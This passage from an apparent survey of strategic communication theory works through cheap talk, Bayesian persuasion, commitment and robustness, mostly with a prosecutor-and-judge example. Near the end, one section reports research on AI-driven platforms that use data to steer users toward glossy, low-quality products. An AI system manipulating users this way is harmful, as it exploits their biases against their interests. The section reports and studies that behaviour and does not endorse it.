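Cheap talk fails completely in the trial because the prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts. Most advisers' interests are closer to their listener's. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows a number, such as a quantity or a price, and a receiver who acts after hearing from him. They proved that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval contains the true number.

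A department head knows how much money his department needs, and a finance officer sets its budget. The finance officer thinks the need is equally likely to be anything between £0 and £100,000, and she wants the budget to match it. The department head always wants £10,000 more than the department needs. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the budget and the amount that person wants.

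He can't credibly name an exact figure. If she believed him, a head who needed £50,000 would ask for £60,000. But he can credibly say whether the need is below or above £30,000. If he says "below", she sets the budget at £15,000, the middle of that range. If he says "above", she sets it at £65,000. A head who needs exactly £30,000 wants £40,000, which is £25,000 from either budget, so he is indifferent between them. One who needs less prefers £15,000, and one who needs more prefers £65,000. No head gains by lying, so she can believe the answer.

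To find how many intervals are possible, write his bias b as a fraction of the whole range. Each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it, to keep the head at each boundary indifferent. The largest possible number of intervals is the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

| Head's bias | Most messages he can credibly use | Officer's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | An exact figure | £0 |
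| £1,000 | 7 | £5,700 |
| £5,000 | 3 | £12,600 |
| £10,000 | 2 | £17,600 |
| £25,000 or more | 1, which tells her nothing | £28,900 |

Typical error here means the square root of her average squared error. With a bias of £5,000, the boundaries are at about £13,000 and £47,000, so he can be fairly exact about small needs but only vague about large ones, which is the direction in which he would exaggerate.

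Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions and before the sender learns the true number, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. If they coordinate on it, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar. Kamenica and Gentzkow's results depart from this usual finding. The original proof that interval equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) gave a counterexample to these and a correct proof in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, so the theorem still holds.

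### Why cheap talk can use only flat lines

The department head can be believed because he thinks some figures are too high, whereas the prosecutor always wants a conviction. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders like the prosecutor, who care only about what the receiver does, such as salespeople on commission, politicians who want votes and lawyers who want a ruling. It shows how to use Kamenica and Gentzkow's graph to find the highest payoff such a sender can get.

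A committed sender can join any two points on the graph with a straight line, and so reach the concave closure. Without commitment he can use only horizontal lines, because every message he sends must give him the same payoff. His best payoff is then the height of the quasiconcave envelope, the lowest curve on or above the graph that has no valleys. Filling every dip in the graph up to the height of its lower side produces this curve.

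The prosecutor's graph is a single step with no dip to fill, so the envelope is the graph itself, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0. The judge does not convict at any belief below 0.3, so no horizontal line at height 1 can span the prior. The value of commitment is the gap between the two curves at the prior, which here is 60 percentage points because the prosecutor never wins a conviction without commitment.

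Cheap talk works better where the graph does have a dip. In Lipnowski and Ravid's main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if she is at least 75 percent sure that it is the good one, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The think tank gets 2 if she passes the second reform, 1 if she passes the first, and 0 if she keeps the status quo, as she does without advice.

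The think tank can't credibly promise to name the good reform, because it prefers the second and would always name it. But it can make its recommendation of the second reform credible by weakening it. Suppose it recommends the second reform whenever that is the good one, and also one-third of the time when the first is. By Bayes' rule, a lawmaker who hears this recommendation believes the second reform is good with probability three-quarters, which leaves her indifferent between it and the status quo. If she then tosses a coin between them, the think tank gets 1 on average, the same as it gets for recommending the first reform. It no longer gains by recommending the second reform over the first, so she can take its advice seriously. Lipnowski and Ravid describe the general principle as gaining credibility by degrading self-serving information.

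A committed think tank would use exactly the same signal, but the lawmaker would not need to toss the coin to discourage cheating, because the think tank could not cheat. She would pass the second reform every time it was recommended, and the think tank's average payoff would rise from 1 to 5/3.

In another example, a seller with several products cares only about making a sale. With cheap talk, the best he can do is tell the buyer which product is best for her, and she can believe him because he gains nothing by misdirecting her. If one product carries a higher commission, she can no longer believe him unless he degrades his recommendation of it, as the think tank does. Lipnowski and Ravid also show that, with finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior either cheap talk already gets the sender his favourite outcome or he would strictly gain from commitment.

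### Commitment and randomising

Kamenica and Lin asked when a sender benefits from commitment, allowing him to care about the state as well as the action. They proved that, with finitely many states and actions and for all but a negligible set of preferences, he benefits if and only if, once he can commit, he strictly gains from randomising. A signal randomises when the same state can produce different messages, as in the prosecutor's best investigation, which gives g to three innocent men in seven and i to the rest. They call a signal partitional if it assigns each state a single message for certain, as an investigation that always reveals the truth does.

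One half of the proof is short. Suppose a committed sender's best signal is partitional. Except in coincidental cases, the receiver then strictly prefers her action after each message, so the sender could occasionally swap one message for another without changing how she responds to either. If in some state he preferred the action that another message produces, he would gain by sending that message now and then instead. Since his signal is already the best, no such state exists. So in every state he likes the action he gets at least as much as any other his messages could produce. That is the condition for cheap talk to work, so he would send the same messages without commitment.

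In the trial, the prosecutor gets 60 convictions if he can randomise and 30 if he can't, so the theorem correctly implies that he values commitment. Kamenica and Lin point out that the theorem doesn't make commitment worthless where the law forbids randomising. A committed prosecutor restricted to partitional investigations would reveal everything and get 30 convictions, which is still better than the zero he gets from cheap talk. They also construct cases in which the sender gains a great deal from commitment and almost nothing from randomising, and cases in which the reverse is true.

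The theorem is useful because persuasion problems are easier to solve than cheap-talk games. To learn whether commitment matters, one can solve the problem with commitment and check whether any of the best signals is partitional. Kamenica and Lin apply this to a school that grades its students. They call a grading policy fair if it gives the same grade to students who are alike in every way that matters to the school or the employer. If the best policy is fair, the school doesn't need to publish it, since it can do as well by grading at its discretion. So a school that gains from binding itself to a policy must prefer to grade unfairly. The prosecutor's investigation is also unfair in this sense, since it treats two innocent men differently according to their shoe size.

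Commitment doesn't help the sender when sender and receiver want exactly the same thing or exactly opposite things. Kamenica and Lin measured how common this is across all possible pairs of preferences. If the receiver has n actions, commitment adds nothing for at least 1/nⁿ of the pairs, and the share approaches that figure as the number of states grows. With many states, it is about a quarter for two actions and one in 27 for three. This calculation counts all mathematically possible preferences equally, so it doesn't measure how often real advisers would gain from committing.

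### Reports that the sender sometimes overwrites

Commitments sometimes fail, as when a usually independent laboratory yields to pressure from its client. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model this with a sender who publicly commissions a report. With some probability, which they call the institution's credibility, the receiver gets the report as designed. Otherwise the sender learns the state and chooses the message himself. The receiver sees the message but cannot tell whether the sender chose it.

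Let the prosecutor's investigation be genuine with probability χ. When he can interfere, he sends g whether or not the man is guilty. Of 100 defendants, he therefore incriminates 70 × (1 − χ) innocent ones by interference alone. The judge convicts after g only if the group contains no more than 30 innocent men, as before. The official investigation can fill whatever room is left. It incriminates all the guilty, and it should incriminate a fraction x of the innocent such that

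(1 − χ) + χx = 3/7

which gives x = 1 − 4/(7χ). This is zero when χ is 4/7 and can't go lower.

| Chance that the report is genuine | Innocent men the official investigation incriminates | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 percent | 60 |
| 0.8 | 29 percent | 60 |
| 0.7 | 18 percent | 60 |
| 4/7, about 0.57 | 0 percent | 60 |
| 0.55 | 0 percent | 0 |

As the institution weakens, the prosecutor commissions a stricter official investigation, which exactly offsets his own interference. He loses no convictions until χ falls below 4/7, where the official investigation is already perfect and he can invent three reports in seven. At χ = 0.55, interference alone would incriminate 31.5 innocent men and 30 guilty ones, so the judge's belief after g would be at most 0.49 and she would acquit everyone. These results assume that the judge knows the rate of interference. If she thought the reports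 more reliable than they are, she would convict on a g that didn't justify it.

Lipnowski and colleagues call the sudden drop a collapse of trust. They prove that one occurs, at some prior and some level of credibility, whenever commitment benefits the sender. It rarely occurs at full credibility, so results that assume perfect commitment usually still hold when commitment is slightly imperfect. In Eilat and Neeman's model, by contrast, the sender's payoff changes continuously as the penalty for deception rises.

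The judge gets 70 verdicts right at every level of χ, so a weaker institution neither helps nor hurts her, but other receivers can gain from one. Lipnowski and colleagues give the example of a head of state who wants a firm to invest in his country and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment, worth 2 to the leader, if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is good, and invests nothing if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is bad. Otherwise it makes a small investment, worth 1.

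If the bank is fully independent, the leader's best report moves the firm's belief to either 1/4 or 3/4, and he gets 1.5 on average. The firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank is independent only with probability two-thirds, that report would no longer persuade the firm to make a large investment, and the leader's best report reveals the state of the economy completely. The firm invests 2 after good news and nothing after bad. The leader's average falls to 4/3, while the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3, because the extra information in the report more than makes up for the interference. If the probability of independence is below two-thirds, even a fully revealing report can't get a large investment, and the leader gets only 1.

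Lipnowski and colleagues call the firm's gain productive mistrust. It happens when a fully credible sender would have kept some bad news vague, as the leader did by leaving the firm's belief at 1/4 instead of telling it that the economy was bad. The prosecutor keeps no bad news vague, because his message clearing the defendant already proves innocence.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) examines a different breach of commitment, to which the leader is also more exposed than the prosecutor. The sender runs his announced investigation in public, but may then run more tests in private and show only the results he likes. The receiver doesn't know how many tests he can run. In settings where the sender always prefers the receiver to be more optimistic, he is sure of his commitment payoff only if his best signal never leaves her at a belief from which he would gain by showing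 her more evidence. The prosecutor is safe because he never wants more evidence after either message, but the leader is exposed because a firm whose belief is 1/4 would invest more if he could produce one favourable study. Further studies wouldn't help him if he had to publish them all, since the good and bad results would balance out. He gains only by hiding the bad ones, and a firm that suspects this will discount the studies he shows.

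### When outsiders see only the totals

A receiver may be able to see how often a sender uses each message without seeing how he assigns them. For example, universities publish their grade distributions, and anyone can tally a credit rating agency's scores. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study what a sender can achieve when he can secretly change how he assigns messages but must keep the promised frequency of each. They call a signal credible if no such change would benefit him.

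The prosecutor's signal is credible even if people can check only how often he sends each message. He has promised that 60 of every 100 defendants will get g. He could clear ten of the guilty men in that group and replace them with ten innocent men without changing the totals, but he would still get 60 convictions, so he has no reason to do it. Lin and Liu show that the same holds for any sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state. By publishing the totals and sticking to them, the prosecutor gets the full 60 convictions, compared with none under cheap talk.

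The prosecutor is indifferent between honesty and tampering here, but a sender who cares even mildly about the state can behave quite differently. Lin and Liu give the example of a used-car seller whose buyer has the judge's prior and threshold, so 30 of every 100 cars are good. The seller gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. With commitment, he would use the prosecutor's signal and sell 60 cars, for a payoff of 120. Without it, he would do better to fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. There would still be 60 passes and 40 fails, but his payoff would rise to 150 if the buyer still bought every car that passed. A rational buyer foresees that those cars would all be bad and doesn't buy at all. No informative signal is credible, so the seller gets only 30, from keeping the good cars.

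A school placing students with an employer can have the same prior, threshold and best signal without this trouble. Lin and Liu's school gets 2 for placing a strong student and 1 for placing a weak one. Swapping strong students for weak ones behind an unchanged grade distribution would lower its payoff, so its promise is credible. This depends on whether the sender and the receiver both gain more from the deal when quality is high. The school and the employer do, and when the receiver has only two actions, such a sender loses nothing by being held only to the overall distribution of its messages. The car buyer wants good cars, but the seller would rather keep them. A prosecutor who slightly preferred to convict the guilty would, like the school, have a reason to keep his promise.

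### What holds real senders to their word

Kamenica and Gentzkow call their commitment assumption strong, but list several settings in which they think it is a reasonable approximation. The clearest is their opening example of a prosecutor and a judge. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the United States Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process if he fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. A prosecutor who wants convictions will report the damaging evidence anyway, so under this rule the judge should see everything he finds. The rule also covers evidence he never asked for. If an unexpected witness clears the defendant, the prosecutor must disclose that too, and he no longer controls what the judge learns.

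Other senders can't avoid knowing the facts, but they can publish a rule for summarising them. A school knows its students' marks and adopts a coarse grading scale, and an agency that rates hospitals chooses a scoring procedure. Organisations also bind themselves, by contract or reputation, to procedures for gathering information. An academic department, for instance, follows fixed rules about what evidence to ask for before a tenure decision.

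Kamenica and Gentzkow regard medical research as an especially clear case of commitment. The major peer-reviewed biomedical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling any subjects. Drug companies must also submit their trial designs to the American regulator in advance, and departing from the design invalidates the study. Tobacco companies that commission outside studies of smoking are more loosely bound. They can limit how precise the research will be, but may find it costly to suppress or distort the results afterwards. The receiver needs no rule when she watches the test herself, as in a public taste test for a soft drink or a limited trial version of software.

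These examples show that commitment is possible, but Kamenica and Gentzkow don't measure how often senders keep their commitments. Some of the rules guard against only one kind of breach. A registry shows that a company ran the trial it announced, but the company could still run other trials unregistered and choose which ones to talk about outside the journals. A prosecutor who sometimes ignores *Brady* is in effect a sender with a weak institution. The 4/7 calculation suggests he can ignore it fairly often before the judge stops believing him.

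Reputation is the source of commitment that needs no law or registry. In *Persuasion for the long run*, James Best and Daniel Quigley study a sender who talks to one receiver after another and is held only by his wish to keep a good public record for accuracy. They find that when all the feedback is public, persuasion frequently requires punishing the sender even though he has kept to the arrangement, even if everyone can monitor his accuracy perfectly. The trial suggests why. Half of the men who get g are innocent under the agreed rule, so each wrongful conviction on the record could be part of the arrangement or a breach of it, and judges who punish breaches will sometimes punish a prosecutor who kept his word. If the record shows only coarse summary statistics, as online ratings commonly do, the sender can sustain any arrangement he prefers to one-off cheap talk without these punishments,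 including the full Bayesian persuasion outcome.

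## How much the sender has to know about the receiver

A prosecutor who always keeps his word can still lose every case if he is slightly wrong about the judge. Suppose he builds his investigation for a prior of 0.3, so that it incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, but the judge's prior is really 0.29. When she sees g, her belief rises only to

P(guilty | g) = 0.29 / (0.29 + 3/7 × 0.71) ≈ 0.488

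and she acquits. She acquits after i too, so he gets no convictions. With an investigation built for 0.29, he would have had 58. He does equally badly if he has her prior right but her threshold is 0.51 instead of 0.5.

The error does so much damage because his best signal leaves the judge exactly indifferent when she convicts, so if her belief is even slightly lower than he expected, every conviction becomes an acquittal. He loses little by underestimating her prior. If it is 0.31, and 31 of every 100 defendants are guilty, she convicts everyone who gets g, and he ends up with about 61 convictions instead of 62. A prosecutor who is unsure of her prior can therefore protect himself by incriminating fewer innocent defendants. If he builds the investigation for a prior of 0.28, a judge whose prior is 0.3 convicts about 57 of every 100 defendants instead of 60, and the investigation still works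 if her prior turns out to be as low as 0.28.

### One number about the judge

Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2022), in *Persuasion without Priors*, combine the receiver's prior β and her threshold r into one number, which they call her optimism:

λ = β(1 − r) / (r(1 − β))

In the trial, λ is the largest fraction of innocent defendants the prosecutor can incriminate before g stops persuading the judge. For the usual judge, λ is 3/7. It is also 3/7 for a judge who has a prior of 0.5 and convicts only if she is at least 70 percent sure of guilt, so the prosecutor's best investigation is the same for both judges.

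Let μ be the fraction of innocent defendants he actually incriminates, and α the true fraction of defendants who are guilty. Compared with a prosecutor who knows λ, he loses

(1 − α)(λ − μ) if μ is at most λ

α + (1 − α)λ if μ is greater than λ

If 30 percent of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can win at most 60 convictions per 100 cases. Incriminating 40 percent of the innocent gets him 58, and incriminating 44 percent gets him none. Whatever share of defendants is guilty, his best choice is to incriminate the largest share of the innocent at which the judge still convicts. He therefore has to know the judge well enough to find that limit, but he doesn't need to know how many defendants are guilty. Without knowing that, he can't predict his number of convictions, but he will still get as many as possible.

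The two sides may also disagree openly about α. Suppose the prosecutor thinks half of all defendants are guilty and the judge thinks 30 percent are, and each knows what the other thinks. He still orders the investigation that incriminates three in seven innocent defendants, because whether g persuades the judge depends on her prior, not his. But he expects her to convict about 71 percent of defendants, while she expects to convict 60 percent.

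Alonso and Câmara (2016) worked out the general case in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*. When the sender and receiver have different priors, a fixed formula converts either one's posterior into the other's, whatever the evidence, so the disagreement gives the sender no new ways to move the receiver's beliefs. It does change how often he expects each message. He can therefore expect the receiver's belief to rise on average, which Bayes plausibility rules out for the receiver herself.

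In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project and can choose what a pilot test will reveal. The project's benefit to her agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and her effort equals her average estimate of the benefit. If they shared a prior, no test could raise her effort on average. They don't share one:

| Benefit | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
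| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The sender can gain from a test even though the receiver is already keen, with an estimate of 1.7 against his 1.1. He expects a test that revealed everything to lower her effort to 1.1 on average. He does better with a test that shows only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, her effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, her effort rises to 1.83, because only 1 and 2 remain and she thinks 2 far more likely. He gives this second result a probability of 0.9 and she gives it 0.6, so he expects an average effort of 1.8 and she expects 1.7.

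Alonso and Câmara prove that such a test exists for almost every pair of priors, provided that there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals her average estimate, and the sender's payoff always responds smoothly to her action. Their result concerns what the sender expects to gain. If the bureaucrat's prior is the accurate one, the test leaves her average effort at 1.7 and the politician gains nothing.

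### Judges he cannot tell apart

A prosecutor who faces many judges may know how their thresholds vary but not each judge's threshold. Suppose the prior is still 0.3, and half the judges convict at 0.5 and the other half only at 0.75. If he can tell them apart, he uses the usual investigation for the lenient judges and gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants. For the strict judges, he incriminates the 30 guilty defendants and only 10 innocent ones, which raises the judges' belief to 0.75 and gets him 40 convictions. His average is 50.

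If the prosecutor can't tell lenient judges from strict ones, he has to use the same investigation for all of them. The usual one persuades only the lenient judges, so he gets 60 convictions from half the judges and none from the rest, an average of 30. The stricter one persuades every judge and gets 40 convictions, so he uses that one.

| | Lenient judges (0.5) | Strict judges (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
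| Convictions per 100, if he can tell them apart | 60 | 40 |
| Convictions per 100, if he can't | 40 | 40 |
| Correct verdicts per 100, if he can tell them apart | 70 | 90 |
| Correct verdicts per 100, if he can't | 90 | 90 |

A lenient judge gets 90 verdicts right when the prosecutor doesn't know whether she is lenient or strict. When he does know, she gets 70 right, the same as with no evidence, so she gains from listening to him only because he doesn't know her type. The strict judges gain nothing in either case, because at their threshold the harm from 10 wrongful convictions cancels out the benefit of 30 correct ones.

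The lenient judge's gain depends on the share of judges who are strict. If more than two-thirds are lenient, the prosecutor does better to give up on persuading the strict ones and return to the usual investigation, and the lenient judges are back to 70 correct verdicts.

Asking the judge for her threshold wouldn't help the prosecutor. In *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022), the sender commits to a menu with one signal for each type of receiver, then asks the receiver to report her type. If the prosecutor offered each judge the investigation that was best for him given the threshold she reported, a lenient judge would report 0.75 to get the investigation meant for a stricter judge. She therefore has good reason to keep her threshold private, or even to randomise it.

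Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their method needs only a small change to handle a sender who is unsure about the receiver. For each belief she might hold, he averages his payoff over everything he doesn't know about her, then draws the concave closure of that average. With two kinds of judge, the graph of his average payoff has two steps instead of one. With many kinds, the steps merge into a slope, and his best signal need not leave the receiver indifferent.

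At the extreme, suppose the prosecutor thinks every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A judge who thinks the defendant is guilty with probability p then convicts with probability p, so the prosecutor's graph is a straight line and he averages 30 convictions whether he reveals everything, something or nothing. If he could learn each judge's threshold before choosing the investigation, he would average 66.

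### Evidence from someone else

The judge may also have information that the prosecutor didn't give her. Kamenica and Gentzkow's averaging still works, whether she has this information beforehand or gathers it after his message, as long as he knows how likely she is to learn each piece of it. The message g leaves her exactly undecided, so even a little extra evidence would be useful to her at that point.

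If he knows about the extra evidence, though, he can allow for it. Suppose she checks the alibi of every man who gets g, and the check clears half of the innocent men and none of the guilty. He can then incriminate 60 innocent men instead of 30. The check clears 30 of them, which leaves 30 innocent and 30 guilty, and she convicts all 60 who remain. She gets 70 verdicts right, as before. If he didn't know about the check, he would incriminate only 30 innocent men, it would clear 15, and she would get 85 verdicts right. But if he incriminated 60 expecting the check to clear half, and it cleared only a third, 40 innocent men would remain with the 30 guilty and she would convict nobody.

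Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, ask what a sender should do if he can't assign probabilities to what else the receiver might learn. In their version of the trial, half of the defendants are innocent, a quarter are guilty of a misdemeanour and a quarter of a felony. The judge convicts if she believes the defendant is at least 2/3 likely to be guilty. She gives a convicted man the maximum sentence, say 10 years, if he is at least 50% likely to be a felon. Below 50%, the sentence gets shorter as that probability falls, down to a minimum of, say, 2 years if he is certainly not a felon. The prosecutor wants the average sentence to be as long as possible.

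If the judge hears only from the prosecutor, his best investigation clears half of the innocent and incriminates everyone else. She convicts 75 of every 100 defendants and gives them 10 years each. But she might also call a witness who knows the truth and wants to keep sentences down. The witness can defeat the prosecutor's plan by proving that a few of the incriminated defendants are felons. Those few go to prison, but the judge's belief in the guilt of the rest falls just below 2/3, so she acquits them.

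The prosecutor could protect himself by revealing everything, leaving the witness nothing to add. Dworczak and Pavan show that he can do better by revealing who is innocent but not which crime each guilty man committed. At worst, the witness reveals the crimes, and the result is the same as if the prosecutor had revealed everything. If no witness appears, every guilty man gets 10 years.

| Investigation | Average sentence, no witness | Average sentence, most hostile witness |
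|---|---|---|
| Clears half of the innocent | 7.5 years | almost 0 |
| Reveals everything | 3 years | 3 years |
| Reveals only who is innocent | 5 years | 3 years |

Their robust sender keeps only the signals with the best possible worst case, then picks the one that would do best if his original assumptions were right. In the simpler trial, where the defendant is either guilty or innocent, this rule forces the prosecutor to reveal everything, because a hostile witness can push the result below what full disclosure would have given him whenever g leaves the judge uncertain. He gets 30 convictions instead of 60, and the judge gets every verdict right, even if no witness comes.

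Dworczak and Pavan find that for every standard solution, there is a robust one that either tells the receiver more or can't be ranked against it by informativeness. This result assumes a very cautious sender. They report that Ju Hu and Xi Weng examined a sender who is only slightly unsure about the receiver's other information, and found that the standard solutions held up.

### When he knows almost nothing about her

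A sender who can't assign probabilities to the receiver's possible preferences needs another standard for judging signals. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, use regret, which is the gap between what the sender gets and what he would have got had he known the receiver's payoffs. He looks for the signal with the smallest regret under whichever receiver payoffs make that regret largest.

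Even if the sender doesn't know whether evidence of guilt makes the judge more or less inclined to do what he wants, he can keep his regret to 50 convictions per 100 cases. With a prior of 0.3, he chooses a signal that moves her belief in guilt to 0 half the time and to 0.6 the other half. If she would do as he wishes at some belief between 0 and 0.6, she will also do so at 0 or at 0.6, so he succeeds at least half the time. Otherwise, her threshold is above 0.6, and even a fully informed sender would succeed less than half the time.

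If the prosecutor knows that the judge is more willing to convict when guilt is more likely, but knows nothing about her threshold, he can cut his regret to 1/e, or about 37 convictions per 100 defendants. He chooses at random how many of every 100 defendants to incriminate, from 37 to 100, with smaller numbers more likely. He always includes the 30 who are guilty, and the judge can see how many he chose. A judge with a threshold of 0.5 then convicts the group if it contains no more than 60 defendants.

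| Judge's threshold | Convictions if he knows it | Average convictions with the random rule | Convictions if he reveals everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 63 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 23 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 0 | 30 |

Babichenko and colleagues consider a regret of 1/e surprisingly low, because it doesn't grow with the number of states as long as the sender knows how the receiver ranks them. But in the trial, a regret of 37 convictions is more than half of what the prosecutor could have won from the usual judge, and he would have done better with her by revealing everything. The random rule mainly protects him against failing to exploit very lenient judges. A prosecutor who cared more about getting some convictions from every judge would reveal everything.

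Without the ranking, regret grows with the number of states. With n states it is at least 1 − 2/√n, so with 100 states a sender can lose at least 80 percentage points. The proof uses a receiver who mildly dislikes accepting in most states, finds it disastrous in a few, and loves it in just one. A sender who knew which states were which could recommend accepting in all but the disastrous ones and persuade her almost every time. A sender who doesn't know will almost certainly either recommend accepting in a disastrous state or fail to recommend it in the one state that makes accepting worthwhile. So when a choice has many aspects, he needs to know her particular tastes, not just roughly how demanding she is.

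Parakhonyak and Sobolev conclude that information about the receiver is "crucially more important" than information about the odds of the states. A sender who knows the receiver's λ exactly loses nothing, even if he knows nothing about how common the good state is. A sender who knows how common it is but knows nothing about λ can lose up to 37 percentage points, and one who knows neither can lose up to 57.

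They also calculate how often an unsure sender recommends the action he wants when the state is bad, which they call lying. If the prosecutor knows only that λ is between 0.38 and 0.48, he incriminates about 38 percent of innocent defendants instead of 43 percent, because he leaves a margin for judges who are harder to persuade. A little uncertainty makes him more truthful, but a lot can make him less so. If λ could be anything from 0 to 1, he incriminates 47 percent of innocent defendants on average. Even then, the usual judge does slightly better, getting about 76 verdicts right instead of 70, because she sees how large a group he has incriminated and disregards g when the group is too big.

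### Learning from what people do

Most senders who lack information about their receivers can collect some. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, imagines a new prosecutor who knows that the judge's threshold is 0.5 and that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants, but doesn't know the judge's prior. If his predecessors all sought as many convictions as possible, as he does, half of those convicted and none of those acquitted were guilty, so the prior is 20 percent. If they all sought as many acquittals as possible, everyone convicted and half of those acquitted were guilty, so the prior is 70 percent.

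The prosecutor's safest course is to assume a prior of 20 percent and incriminate every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. He is then sure to get convictions in 40 percent of cases again, and in more if the prior is higher. If the prior is 30 percent, he gets about 48 percent, compared with the 60 percent he could have had if he had known it. So with a single published statistic and no details of any case, he can be sure of doing at least as well as his predecessors.

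This guarantee disappears when the receiver has two actions and there are three or more states. In a used-car version of one of Rosenthal's examples, a buyer loses 2 on a wreck, loses 1 on a mediocre car and gains 1 on a sound one, and the dealer knows only that buyers have taken half of all cars. If half of the cars are wrecks, a quarter are mediocre and a quarter are sound, his best inspection fails the wrecks and passes the rest, and buyers just break even on the cars that pass. But the same sales record is possible if there are no wrecks and three-quarters of the cars are mediocre. That inspection would then pass every car, and nobody would buy. Rosenthal proves that, unless buyers have taken either every car or none, no signal is certain to match the past record. The dealer can solve this by finding out how common each kind of bad car is.

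A sender can also learn how often each state occurs as he goes. Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, study a sender, such as a video platform deciding whether to recommend a new channel, who knows the receivers' payoffs but not these frequencies. He sees the true state in each round and keeps a list of the priors that are still plausible given what he has seen. He then uses a signal that would persuade the receiver under every prior on the list.

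This is the safety margin from the 0.29 example, and it shrinks as he gains experience. After 100 defendants, his estimate of the guilty share is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and after 10,000 by about half a point. For each point of margin, he loses a little over one conviction per 100 cases. Since the error after T cases is roughly proportional to 1/√T, his total loss grows roughly as √T, and his loss per case goes to zero. Zu and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

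*Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2020) studies a sender who knows the prior but not which type of receiver he will meet each round. Even when an adversary picks the type from a finite list, the sender's average loss per round goes to zero. For a sender who gets only partial feedback, *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) cut the total loss over T rounds from about T^(4/5) to about √T, the best possible rate. Ignoring constants, that means about 100 lost sales in 10,000 rounds instead of about 1,600.

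Computation is a more serious obstacle. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee these results in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2020 along with its referees' reports. One referee was surprised that even a sender who knows how common each type is can't quickly find a nearly optimal signal. Bernasconi and colleagues avoid this problem by letting receivers report their types.

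These senders still know a lot at the start. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) points out that the sender in the 2020 model has to know the prior, every possible receiver type and each type's payoffs. In the 2024 method, the sender does not know the receiver's payoffs in advance and instead learns exactly how she responds.

The standard of success in the 2020 paper is also modest, because the sender's loss goes to zero only in comparison with the best single signal he could have used on everyone. With the lenient and strict judges, that signal gets 40 convictions, however many judges he has seen. To get the other 10, he must recognise which kind of judge he is facing before he chooses the investigation. He therefore needs a model of each judge, not just knowledge of the population, to take away the lenient judge's gain.

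### When the platform knows what will mislead her

In all of these models the receiver interprets her evidence correctly. A sender with enough data might also learn where she is likely to misinterpret it. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user one of several products while she slowly learns how good they are. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are, which distorts what she learns.

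Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of the work, explains where the platform's advantage comes from. Gloss might be an attractive appearance, or a bias that makes people overrate some kind of product for a time. The user can't easily separate gloss from quality because she has only her own experience of the product. The platform has the experience of many similar users, so it can predict which products will impress her more than they should. In Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, Makhdoumi gives impulse buying as an example of behaviour whose causes platforms can predict and use for gain.

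The same data can also help the user, because it gives the platform a better estimate of quality. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how long gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the platform has little time to profit from it, and users are better off with AI than without it. If it lasts, the platform profits more by steering users towards glossy products, which leaves them worse off.

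Unlike the receiver in Bayesian persuasion, the user of this platform can lose on average, because she doesn't know how much gloss has inflated what she sees. The model also predicts that a wider choice of products can hurt her, since the platform can then show her more that are glossy and of low quality. The model gives conditions for harm, but measuring how much personal data adds to persuasion in practice takes trials with real people.

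## What a rational receiver can do in defence

Unlike the user of such a platform, the judge knows exactly how her evidence was produced, so on average she can't do worse by listening to the prosecutor than by ignoring him.

If the judge ignores the prosecutor and acquits everyone, she gets 70 verdicts in 100 right. His investigation sorts the defendants into groups, one for each message, without changing who is guilty. She convicts a group only if that gets at least as many verdicts right as acquitting it, so no group ends up with fewer correct verdicts than before, and the total can't fall below 70. The same argument covers any number of states and actions, because after every message she can still do whatever she would have done without evidence.

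The guarantee holds only if she reads the signal correctly. If she thinks the investigation incriminates three innocent men in seven when it really incriminates six, she convicts 30 guilty men and 60 innocent ones, and gets 40 verdicts right. The guarantee is also only a minimum, and the prosecutor's best investigation gives her no more than that. A defence helps her only if it raises the minimum or gives him a reason to offer her more.

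### Suspicion and lie detection

Asking what the prosecutor wants gives the judge no further protection, because she has already allowed for his motive. If she took g as proof of guilt, her belief that the defendant is guilty would rise to 1. It rises only to 0.5 because she knows how he produced g, and he chose the investigation knowing she would take this into account.

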